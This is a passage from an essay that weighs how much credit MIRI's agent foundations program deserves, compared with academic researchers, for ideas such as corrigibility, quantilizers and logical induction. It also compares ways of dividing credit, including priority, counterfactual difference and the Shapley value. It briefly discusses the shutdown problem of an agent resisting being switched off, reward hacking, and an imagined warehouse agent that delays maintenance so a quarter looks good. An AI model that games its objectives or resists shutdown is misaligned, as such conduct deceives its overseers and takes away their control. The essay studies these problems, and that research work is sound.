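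Two groups can also take up the same problem because of a common cause, such as a book, a conference or a grant. One possible common cause is *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people could lose control of an AI much more intelligent than themselves. If the book had prompted both groups, academics would have read it even without the program, and their work would be fair evidence that they would have reached the idea anyway.

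A common cause has to come before the work on both sides, and the dates rule out some candidates. The best-known conference on the subject took place in January 2015, three months after MIRI released *Corrigibility*, so it could have influenced the Berkeley group but not that paper. *Superintelligence* is harder to rule out, but people around MIRI were already discussing the word "corrigible" in May 2014, before the book came out, and Armstrong had written about utility indifference in 2010.

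Influence can also pass through an intermediary. A student who had read Bostrom but never heard of MIRI might still owe something to MIRI if Bostrom did. In 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* named Yudkowsky and Bostrom together as the first people known to have made two of the arguments it described as plausible. But Yudkowsky's early writing was separate from the mathematical program that MIRI began in 2013. Without that program, his essays would still have existed, and Bostrom would probably have written much the same book.

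### Puerto Rico and the grants

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, organized the January 2015 conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI conference* (2015), the aim was to bring leading AI researchers together with experts in economics, law and ethics to find promising research directions.

People from the program were there too. *The Future of AI* (2015), by the Future of Life Institute, lists Armstrong among the attendees. The institute's schedule includes a session on whether "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's old term, was possible. Bostrom, Elon Musk, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave talks, and Yudkowsky was on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Academics therefore had a chance to hear about the program's work, but nobody can check what they heard, because the organizers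 kept out the press and barred participants from sharing one another's statements without permission.

An open letter on research priorities followed. Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote the first drafts of the letter and the research document attached to it, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dewey then worked. More than five thousand people signed, but Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how many of them meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI, since the document covered many other issues.

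Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute 10 million dollars for research grants. Applications opened on January 22, according to the institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). The institute received about 300, for nearly 100 million dollars in total. MIRI had raised about 1.2 million dollars in 2014.

The response to the call shows that many researchers were willing to work on a topic it covered once there was money for it. That isn't evidence that 300 groups were about to work on the program's problems, since the call also covered autonomous weapons, liability law and the labor market, and academics apply for grants partly because they need funding.

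Russell received one of the awards. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, gives the recommended amount as $342,727, for a project on AI systems that learn what people want by observing them. That method is the Berkeley group's own contribution to the off-switch game, so the grant may have helped pay for it, but the grant is not evidence about where the shutdown problem came from.

Tallinn is the most useful person to consider when asking whether the conference would have happened without the program. He was a major donor to MIRI and went on to co-found both the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Open Philanthropy lists conversations with him in 2011, before MIRI began its mathematical period. So he helped bring about work on both sides, and his interest didn't depend on the program's papers, though MIRI's earlier advocacy may well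 have encouraged it.

According to the *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, Soares later described the conference as the point when academics began to pay serious attention to AI risk. From then on, nearly any academic working on the subject could have heard of MIRI. *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reports that all three of the center's founders took part in a second conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Documents from before 2015 are therefore the best guide to what academics would have done on their own.

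### How Stuart Russell came to the subject

Russell was thinking about the long-term effects of AI before MIRI existed. His 1994 textbook ended with the question "What if we succeed?", according to *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, a blogger's report of a lecture in Cambridge. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking most people in the field weren't interested in the question.

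Russell described the workshop to GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) is GiveWell's summary rather than Russell's own text, but it predates *Superintelligence*, *Corrigibility* and the Puerto Rico conference.

Russell already thought it was unclear how to write a utility function that wouldn't lead a machine to unacceptable decisions. Training the machine with rewards didn't avoid this difficulty, because someone still had to define when it had done well. He thought Bostrom's "paperclip argument", in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the world to do it, applied to both approaches. The summary mentions neither MIRI nor the problem of an agent that resists being switched off. It does mention a "fringe" of the AI community, usually without strong technical credentials, that had worried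 about advanced machines for years, and Russell may have had MIRI in mind.

He thought the main obstacle was that researchers had no technical framework to work in. He suggested a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers. He expected that they would then need a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results, after which government funding might follow.

This forecast is the closest thing to a record of what academics would have done without *Corrigibility*. If the retreat had taken place in early 2015, "a few years" would mean about 2017 or 2018. Hadfield-Menell presented the off-switch game in June 2016, so the Berkeley group was perhaps one or two years ahead of Russell's forecast. MIRI's paper, Bostrom's book and Musk's money all helped, and no one can separate their effects. The forecast was also for a framework of some kind. Given what Russell was thinking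 about in 2014, the framework would probably have been about learning people's values, and shutdown might have come up only later.

Other academics may have been more receptive than Russell thought. Two months after Russell's conversation, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University told GiveWell that the AI community was concerned about the risks of advanced AI to society (*A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, 2014). But those risks can include unemployment and surveillance, and researchers can worry about both without asking whether a machine would let them turn it off.

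Russell's position had hardened by the time of another Cambridge lecture. In an abstract published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he argued that AI needed "a fundamental reorientation". The abstract mentions recent warnings from Stephen Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates. The public debate had changed too, so his change of tone can't be attributed to MIRI alone.

### Open Philanthropy and its advisers

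The longest documented connection is through Open Philanthropy. GiveWell's staff spoke with people from MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, in February 2011. In 2013 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky and two scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, met MIRI to discuss its strategy, and Karnofsky had a similar meeting in 2014. Open Philanthropy later wrote that its conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually make it a focus area. MIRI clearly influenced a funder, which affected how much research other people could afford to do, but affected their ideas only indirectly.

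Open Philanthropy's advisers link the program to the academic work more directly. In 2016 it asked four of them, Amodei, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Paul Christiano, to review MIRI's recent papers. That same year all four, with two others, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which named reward hacking as a research problem. Christiano had also written a report for MIRI in 2014. So most of the people who brought the subject to machine learning researchers knew the program well, and two of them had met its leaders in 2013.

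This makes it plausible that the program influenced the academics, but doesn't show what the influence was. They may have got the general worry about badly specified objectives from MIRI, from Bostrom, or from watching their own systems fail.

The program may also have delayed some academic work. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of talking about value alignment had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it "for fear of being associated with MIRI". A researcher with this fear would also have had a reason not to cite MIRI, so a missing citation is weaker evidence of independence here than in most fields.

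### What academics took up and what they left alone

Open Philanthropy's review also gave outside academics a chance to respond to the program's work. It examined five results, four of them about logical uncertainty. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student reviewed all but one of the five. They and the advisers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the exception of a paper on machine-checked proofs by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

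MIRI had predicted that, without much more discussion, reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. The academics also never saw the logical induction result. MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it, after an in-person presentation.

By then Dewey had moved to Open Philanthropy, where he spent about 100 hours trying to understand the program's agenda. In 2017 he published an assessment of its work on highly reliable agent design, which includes logical induction. He gave this work around a 10% chance of significantly helping to build safe AI, partly because it had few strong advocates among AI researchers. But he found much more academic interest in MIRI's other topics. Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his research, and people at his Berkeley center were publishing on corrigibility.

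Dewey treated the lack of interest as a sign that the work was less promising. It also suggests that other academics were unlikely to start working on logical uncertainty without being asked, since even specialists who had read about it didn't want to. Dewey thought that other researchers and funders were especially likely to neglect this work.

Defenders of the program could argue that academics ignored it for social reasons. Dewey took this seriously, because MIRI's work on decision theory had won few advocates among philosophers even though he thought it was good philosophy. He doubted that social reasons fully explained the neglect of logical uncertainty, since the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and carefully. The implication for timing is similar either way, because a problem also goes unsolved when academics avoid it for bad reasons.

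The academics' quick interest in corrigibility is harder to interpret. They may have been close to stating the shutdown problem themselves, or they may have had the tools to study it but not thought of it until MIRI raised it. The summary of Russell's 2014 conversation doesn't mention shutdown, which favors the second explanation, but only slightly, because a summary of one conversation leaves a lot out.

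### Counting heads

Some people think academia and industry would have supplied much of the needed research anyway. One argument for this view is a rough estimate from 2020 that compares the number of researchers in two groups. About 110 people who worked on AI safety for its own sake, at places such as MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the safety teams of AI companies, had published in 2019. There were between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. Even if very few of these academics do relevant work, their combined contribution could be large.

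The relevant share *R* of academic work is

$$R = C\,c\,\ell + S\,\ell,$$

where *C* is the share of work on making AI more capable, *c* is the part of that work that also makes current systems safer, *S* is the share directly about the safety of current systems, and ℓ is the part of such safety work that will also help with much more advanced AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is 90%, *c* and *S* are both 5%, and ℓ is 10%. Then *R* is 0.95%, or about 800 people out of 84,000. The estimate treats their work as 80% less useful than research aimed at the problem, so they count as 160 dedicated researchers, which is more than the 110 on the other side. The estimate leaves out industry and every academic field except computer science.

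Critics mostly attacked the 80% discount, arguing that the hard problems need focused attention and that people trying to do something else seldom solve them. One critic guessed that dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the work by value, which in this example would require a discount of about 94%. Another would not have been surprised by a discount of 98%, which would make the 800 academics equivalent to 16 dedicated researchers.

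The estimate also didn't match its own examples. It listed nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, then two from dedicated researchers in a single year that seemed more significant than any of the nine. Its author replied that the nine were only the ones readily available.

A bigger problem for judging the program is that the estimate counts academics who were working after the book, the conference and the grants. It excludes Russell's center, an obvious case of influence, but still includes people elsewhere whom the center or MIRI had influenced. A headcount of academics in 2020 can't show how much of this work they would have been doing without MIRI.

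It also can't show what questions they would have asked. One defender argued that progress on deep mathematical questions tends to come from academics who are free to follow their curiosity and happen to know the right things. Gaifman and Todorov fit this description well, but neither was trying to control an AI.

### An imagined history without Yudkowsky

The opposing view is that without MIRI, people would have noticed the problems late or seen them as something else. An imagined history written in 2025 describes a world in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom or to the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and Russell never worried about AI. In that world, neither company exists, cloud providers sell language models as dull office infrastructure, and hardly anyone trains them on human preferences because it costs too much.

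In this world, a list like Krakovna's appears only in 2026. Its best-known example is an agent that manages warehouse robots and delays maintenance until just after a reporting period ends, so the quarter looks impressive and the next month is bad. Engineers treat the list as a set of faults to patch, not as a warning that objectives in general are hard to specify. Some laboratories fund research on the problem, but only because breakdowns cost money, and vendors sell "variance control" instead of safety.

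The author admits that none of this is evidence. One critic thought the world of 2025 would look much the same without Yudkowsky or Bostrom, with AI progress perhaps six months to a year behind and less attention to alignment. The critic said people already knew about thinking machines from philosophy classes, science fiction and the chess computer Deep Blue, and that Yudkowsky's introductions between founders and funders mostly sped up what others were trying to do. The author replied that people find it hard to imagine technology taking a different path, and gave the example of solar power, which people largely abandoned for a couple of decades.

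The story is least convincing about dates. The idea for the evolutionary researchers' collection was older than the program, so there is no good reason to think a list of failures would have had to wait until 2026. The story also removes too much from history. Six years before Yudkowsky founded MIRI, Russell was already asking what would happen if AI succeeded, so removing Yudkowsky doesn't remove Russell's worry. The right comparison for judging what the agent foundations program contributed is a world without its papers that still has Yudkowsky's essays, DeepMind and Bostrom's book.

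The argument that the program prompted the academic work is more convincing about how that work was framed. The evolutionary researchers did mostly patch their failures one at a time, and engineers can fix many faults without a general theory of why they occur. Even the critic expected that there would have been less work on alignment without MIRI. Academics might have published the same observations under headings such as reliability or debugging, and a reader looking for the shutdown problem might have found only a discussion of how to build an emergency stop.

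### Testing both views on the four ideas

| Academic work | Date | Could the program have prompted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | 2016 | Yes, and Hadfield-Menell says it did |
| Reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 2016 | Plausibly, since most of its authors knew MIRI's work |
| Failures in digital evolution | Cases from the 1990s, collected in 2018 | Not the cases, though perhaps some of the discussion of AI safety |
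| KL control | 1996–2006 | No |
| Gaifman's coherent probabilities | 1964 | No |
| Defensive forecasting | 2005 | No |

Both views are partly right, about different ideas. Academics would probably have recognized reward hacking on their own, since the evolutionary researchers already had cases of it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had authors who were in contact with MIRI, so it is unclear whether machine learning researchers would otherwise have treated these cases as one general problem as early as 2016. They might have taken another year or two.

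"The Off-Switch Game" can't support that expectation for the shutdown problem, because the Berkeley group started from MIRI's paper. Russell's 2014 forecast and his long-standing interest still make it likely that some formal work on controlling advanced AI would have come out of Berkeley before 2020. They are also consistent with a delay of two to five years in work on the shutdown problem itself.

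Control theorists and logicians certainly worked independently of the program. But they had gone years without addressing the program's questions before it took them up, so their early start isn't evidence that they were about to answer them.

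## Dividing the credit between the program and academia

Two people can agree that academics would have reached an idea two years later and still disagree about how much credit the program deserves, because they may divide credit by different rules. Under one rule, the program gets credit for being first. Under another, it gets credit only for the two years it saved. Under a third, the academics who were close behind also get some of the credit.

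### All the credit to the first

Scientists traditionally credit a discovery to whoever made it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends this custom as an efficient way to spread researchers across different projects. Making the same discovery a second time usually adds little for society. If only the first discoverer is rewarded, some researchers have a reason to leave the most promising project for one with fewer rivals.

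The rule is also easy to apply, because it depends only on dates and not on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. But it gives someone who was a month ahead of a rival the same credit as someone who was fifty years ahead.

The first discoverer often doesn't get the credit. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that prestige builds up as scientists credit whichever name they know. Biologists credit Ernst Mayr, who wrote in the 1960s, with a distinction between two kinds of biological cause that J. Baker had made in the 1930s. James Sakoda published a more general version of Thomas Schelling's famous model of segregation one issue earlier in the same journal, but Schelling later wrote a book for a wider audience. Something similar could happen to Vovk if most people who care about AI safety first learn of his pricing method from the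 logical induction paper.

Scientists also share credit more evenly than the rule requires. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races in which separate teams of structural biologists had finished work on the same molecule before either result was public. The losing paper received 44% of the pair's citations, 21% fewer than the winner. Reputation also affected the split, with well-known labs getting 65% of the citations when they beat obscure ones, and obscure labs getting only 46% when they beat well-known ones. MIRI had little standing among academics in 2015, so citation counts may understate how often it was first.

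### Credit for the difference made

Bostrom thinks of a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one. Haggstrom (2014) explains in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* that the discovery is then worth only as much as having the information sooner, however important the information is. Funders usually care about this counterfactual credit.

The rule gives strange results when two groups get the same result at the same time. Haggstrom's example is Parisi's conjecture in mathematics, for which two groups announced proofs on the same day. Suppose neither group had influenced the other, the second proof added nothing, and the proof would have taken another ten years without either group. Then neither group made any difference by itself, because the other would have supplied the proof anyway, but together they brought it forward by ten years.

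*The Function of Prizes*, a blog post about the mathematician Atle Selberg, argues that if prizes exist to encourage progress, simultaneous discoverers should get nothing, which would push researchers to coordinate instead of duplicating each other's work. A commenter objected that nobody can tell in advance how many people will solve a problem. A prize small enough to discourage duplicate solutions therefore also makes it more likely that nobody will solve the problem.

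### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of cooperation, avoids the paradox. Imagine that the parties arrive one at a time, and give each party credit for whatever it adds when it arrives. Then average over every possible order of arrival. If *v* is the value that a group would produce by itself, the program's share with two parties is

$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\, v(P) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[v(P, A) - v(A)\bigr],$$

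where *P* is the program and *A* is academia.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends this rule for measuring one's impact and applies it to the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other, so if credit is the difference each made, both get zero. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which they could have arrived. In each order, the first adds all of calculus and the second adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. Haggstrom's two groups would likewise get five years each.

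Sempere's main argument is that no other rule meets a few simple conditions. The shares must add up to the total, equal contributors must get equal shares, and someone who never adds anything must get nothing. If a project has two stages, each party's share of the whole must be the sum of its shares of the stages. Because of this last condition, we can divide the credit for a problem and a theorem separately and then add the results.

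### How the delay changes the shares

Suppose that an idea is worth 1 unit a year for ten years, and that academia would have had it two years late. The program alone yields 10 units, academia alone yields 8, and both together yield 10. The program's absence would have cost 2 units and academia's would have cost nothing. The Shapley shares are

$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 8) = 6, \qquad \phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 10) = 4.$$

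If the delay is *d* years, up to a maximum of ten, the program gets *d* units of credit when credit is measured by the difference the program made, and (10 + *d*)/2 units when it is measured by the Shapley value.

| Delay without the program | Program's credit if the first takes all | Program's credit by difference made | Shapley shares (program, academia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 5 and 5 |
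| 2 years | 10 | 2 | 6 and 4 |
| 5 years | 10 | 5 | 7.5 and 2.5 |
| 8 years | 10 | 8 | 9 and 1 |
| 10 years | 10 | 10 | 10 and 0 |

Depending on the rule, the program's credit ranges from 2 to 10 with a two-year delay and from 8 to 10 with an eight-year delay. The choice of rule therefore matters much less if the delay was long, but anyone who thinks it was short needs to say which rule they are using.

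The Shapley shares also depend on how one counts the parties. If academia consists of two groups, and either would have had the idea two years late, the program's share falls from 6 to about 4.7. With *n* such groups it is

$$\phi_P = \frac{10 + 2n}{n + 1},$$

which is 2.8 for nine groups and approaches 2, the difference made, as the number grows. So the two rules nearly agree when many people could have had the idea, and the Shapley value is most generous to the program when academia had only one serious rival.

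### Objections to the Shapley value

In the example, academia gets 4 units for an idea it didn't produce. Sempere accepts results like this. If an organization has a job worth 100 units and three equally good applicants, he gives the organization 75 and each applicant 8.33, including the two who don't get the job. This may be a reasonable measure of how replaceable everyone was, but it is an odd basis for thanking people. Splitting credit this way seems fairer for Newton and Leibniz, who both did the work, than for logicians who might have found logical induction but never tried.

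Another objection is that sharing credit can lead to bad decisions. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised it against a simpler view, on which each person gets an equal share of what a group achieves. Carter retells one of his cases in *Dilemmas*. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people have to stand on a platform to raise them. A fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. Your equal share of the miners is 25, which is more than ten, so you stay and the ten die needlessly. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* discusses another of his cases, in which nobody can replace you and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Since fifty is more than 25, you leave, and all hundred miners die.

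Simple use of the Shapley value leads to the same mistakes. In the first case, five people could fill four places, so each gets credit for 20, which is still more than ten. Defenders reply that this misapplies the method, because if the other rescuers have already decided, their choices are part of the situation and only your decision remains open. Sempere notes that with only one party, the Shapley value equals the difference that party makes.

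Judging options by the difference each person makes can also mislead people who are still deciding what to work on. Sempere imagines twenty people who can either join a project worth 100 units that needs all of them, or each do something worth 10 units alone. If the other nineteen join, each person makes a difference of 100 by joining too, so they all join and produce 100 units instead of the 200 they could have produced separately. The Shapley value credits each person with only 5 units for joining, so they work alone.

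A single funder should therefore judge a grant by the difference it can be expected to make, estimated in advance, as long as other funders' plans don't depend on the decision. Suppose three teams are looking for the same result, and each has an independent 50% chance of finding it. Each team then has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. If all three succeed, none of them made a difference in hindsight, but each was still worth funding if the result was valuable enough. Likewise, a grant to MIRI in 2014 could have been a good bet even if academics later turned out to be close behind.

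The most practical objection to the Shapley value is that nobody knows the numbers needed to calculate it. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) explain the method with two farmers moving a rock that neither can lift alone. The first to arrive adds nothing and the second makes it possible to move the rock, so averaged over both orders of arrival, each adds half. This works because the farmers know that the job takes exactly two people. Côté and Steuwer argue that in most cases that matter, we don't know what groups that never existed would have achieved.

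Dividing the credit requires guesswork, which is a serious problem. To find the difference the program made, we need to guess what academia would have done alone. To calculate the Shapley value, we also need to guess what the program would have done alone.

### Applying the rules to the four ideas

The figures in the table below are the program's credit out of 10. They are based on the delays estimated for each case, which are rough judgments and in places little better than guesses. The calculation treats academia as one group and assumes that each part of an idea was worth 1 unit a year for ten years from when it first appeared. "The program alone" means the program with earlier academic work but no further help.

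| Part of the idea | Estimated delay | If the first takes all | By difference made | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrigibility** | | | | |
| Problem: a formal shutdown problem | 2–5 years | 10 | 2–5 | 6–7.5 |
| Problem: the full list of requirements | 5–10 years | 10 | 5–10 | 7.5–10 |
| Name | Close to none | 10 | About 0 | About 5 |
| Theorem: when a robot should defer (Berkeley) | 0–2 years | 0 | 0–2 | 0–1 |
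| **Quantilizers** | | | | |
| Method: choosing actions from the top fraction | 0–2 years | 10 | 0–2 | 5–6 |
| Theorem: the 1/*q* bound | 2–7 years | 10 | 2–7 | 6–8.5 |
| Theorem: optimality | 3–10 years | 10 | 3–10 | 6.5–10 |
| **Goodhart taxonomy** | | | | |
| Problem: proxies fail under pressure | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method: sorting failures by cause | 1–5 years | 10 | 1–5 | 5.5–7.5 |
| **Logical induction** | | | | |
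| Method: setting prices so that no trader can profit | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem: a criterion based on efficient bookies | 5–10 years | 10 | 5–10 | 7.5–10 |
| Theorem: an algorithm that meets it, and its properties | 5–20 years | 10 | 5–10 | 7.5–10 |

Each figure is a share of one part's value, so the column has no meaningful total. Half the credit for the word "corrigibility" is worth much less than half the credit for a theorem. The table leaves out the KL penalty and Gaifman's coherent probabilities, for which the program gets no credit under any rule.

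The rule for dividing credit matters most for the idea of choosing actions from the top fraction. Taylor gets all the credit if it goes to whoever was first, about half under the Shapley value, and almost none if it depends on the difference made, because other researchers seem to have found the method again within two years. For logical induction, the program generally gets most of the credit whichever rule is used. The exception is the pricing step, which Vovk and his colleagues had published more than ten years earlier, so even the Shapley value gives the program no credit for it over a ten-year period.

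The theorem about deferring needs a different calculation, because the program didn't prove it and probably would not have done so within ten years. The program contributed by prompting the Berkeley group to work on the shutdown problem. If this saved two years, the theorem would have been worth 8 units without the program and nothing without Berkeley. Crediting each with the difference it made gives the program 2 and Berkeley 10, which adds up to more than the 10 units the theorem was worth. The Shapley shares, 1 for the program and 9 for Berkeley, add up to 10.

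Taking earlier academic work as given is generous to the program. Garrabrant and colleagues relied on Gaifman's notion of coherence and on academic research into learning algorithms. If that work counts as academia's contribution and the program could have done nothing without it, the program alone produces 0. Its Shapley share is then half the delay, which for the logical induction algorithm is 2.5 to 5 units instead of 7.5 to 10. The difference the program made stays the same, because academia would still have had all its own work without the program. This is a good reason to judge the program by the difference it made, even though the Shapley value is better for dividing credit between people who finished together.

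### Ideas that nobody used

The table assumes that each part was useful from its first year, which is doubtful for several of them. Suppose that academia would have had an idea eight years after the program did, but nobody had a use for it during the first six years. The program's version is worth 4 units, from the last four years, and academia's would have been worth 2, so the program made a difference of 2 units instead of 8. If nobody needed the idea until academia would have had it anyway, the difference is zero, though the program still gets full credit for being first.

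Bostrom adds that when people use a result only to develop more theory, having it slightly sooner is very valuable only if that theory is important and urgent. Taylor's bound and logical induction have both done poorly by this standard so far. Few people outside the program's circle have built on either, so the difference they made is probably well below the figures in the table.

A commenter on Haggstrom's post objected that nobody can say in advance when a result will be needed. Google's early method of ranking web pages relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was then about a century old. Google would not have been affected if the theorem had been proved fifty years later, but it would have been if the delay had been two hundred years. Haggstrom replied that researchers still have to choose what to work on and can only make their best guess. The same uncertainty applies to the program.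 If engineers start using Taylor's bound in 2030, having it since 2015 will matter only if it would otherwise have appeared after 2030. That would be a delay of more than fifteen years, much longer than the estimated one.

### What the researchers might have done instead

Bostrom also thinks one should compare a discovery with what the same person could have achieved on another problem. If an idea made a difference of 5 units, but its discoverers would otherwise have found something worth 3, the net gain from their choice of problem was 2. Garrabrant spent more than two years looking for logical induction. For the program, the alternative might have been more work on corrigibility, which academics were more ready to take up.

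Solving a problem early can increase the program's credit by freeing academics to work on something else. Suppose the program found an idea two years before academics would have, and having it earlier was worth 2 units. If academics used the time they saved to produce something else worth 3 units, the program's total contribution was 5 units.

But if the program drew academics toward its own problems, they did less of their other work. Sempere gives a similar example about charities. One charity commits 1 million dollars, which attracts 400,000 from a second donor who would otherwise have spent it on something half as useful. The first charity made a difference worth 1.2 million dollars, because it gets credit for its own million and only the 200,000 improvement in how the second donor's money was used. Its Shapley value is 1.1 million. Likewise, the program deserves credit for prompting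 the off-switch game only to the extent that the game was more valuable than whatever else Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues would have done with CIRL.

Finally, the amount of credit depends on whether one imagines a world without MIRI or a world without the program's researchers. Demski and Armstrong, for instance, might have continued their earlier work without MIRI, perhaps more slowly. The delays in the table are for a world in which nobody in the program had the ideas, so they probably overstate what MIRI achieved by employing people or paying for their workshops.
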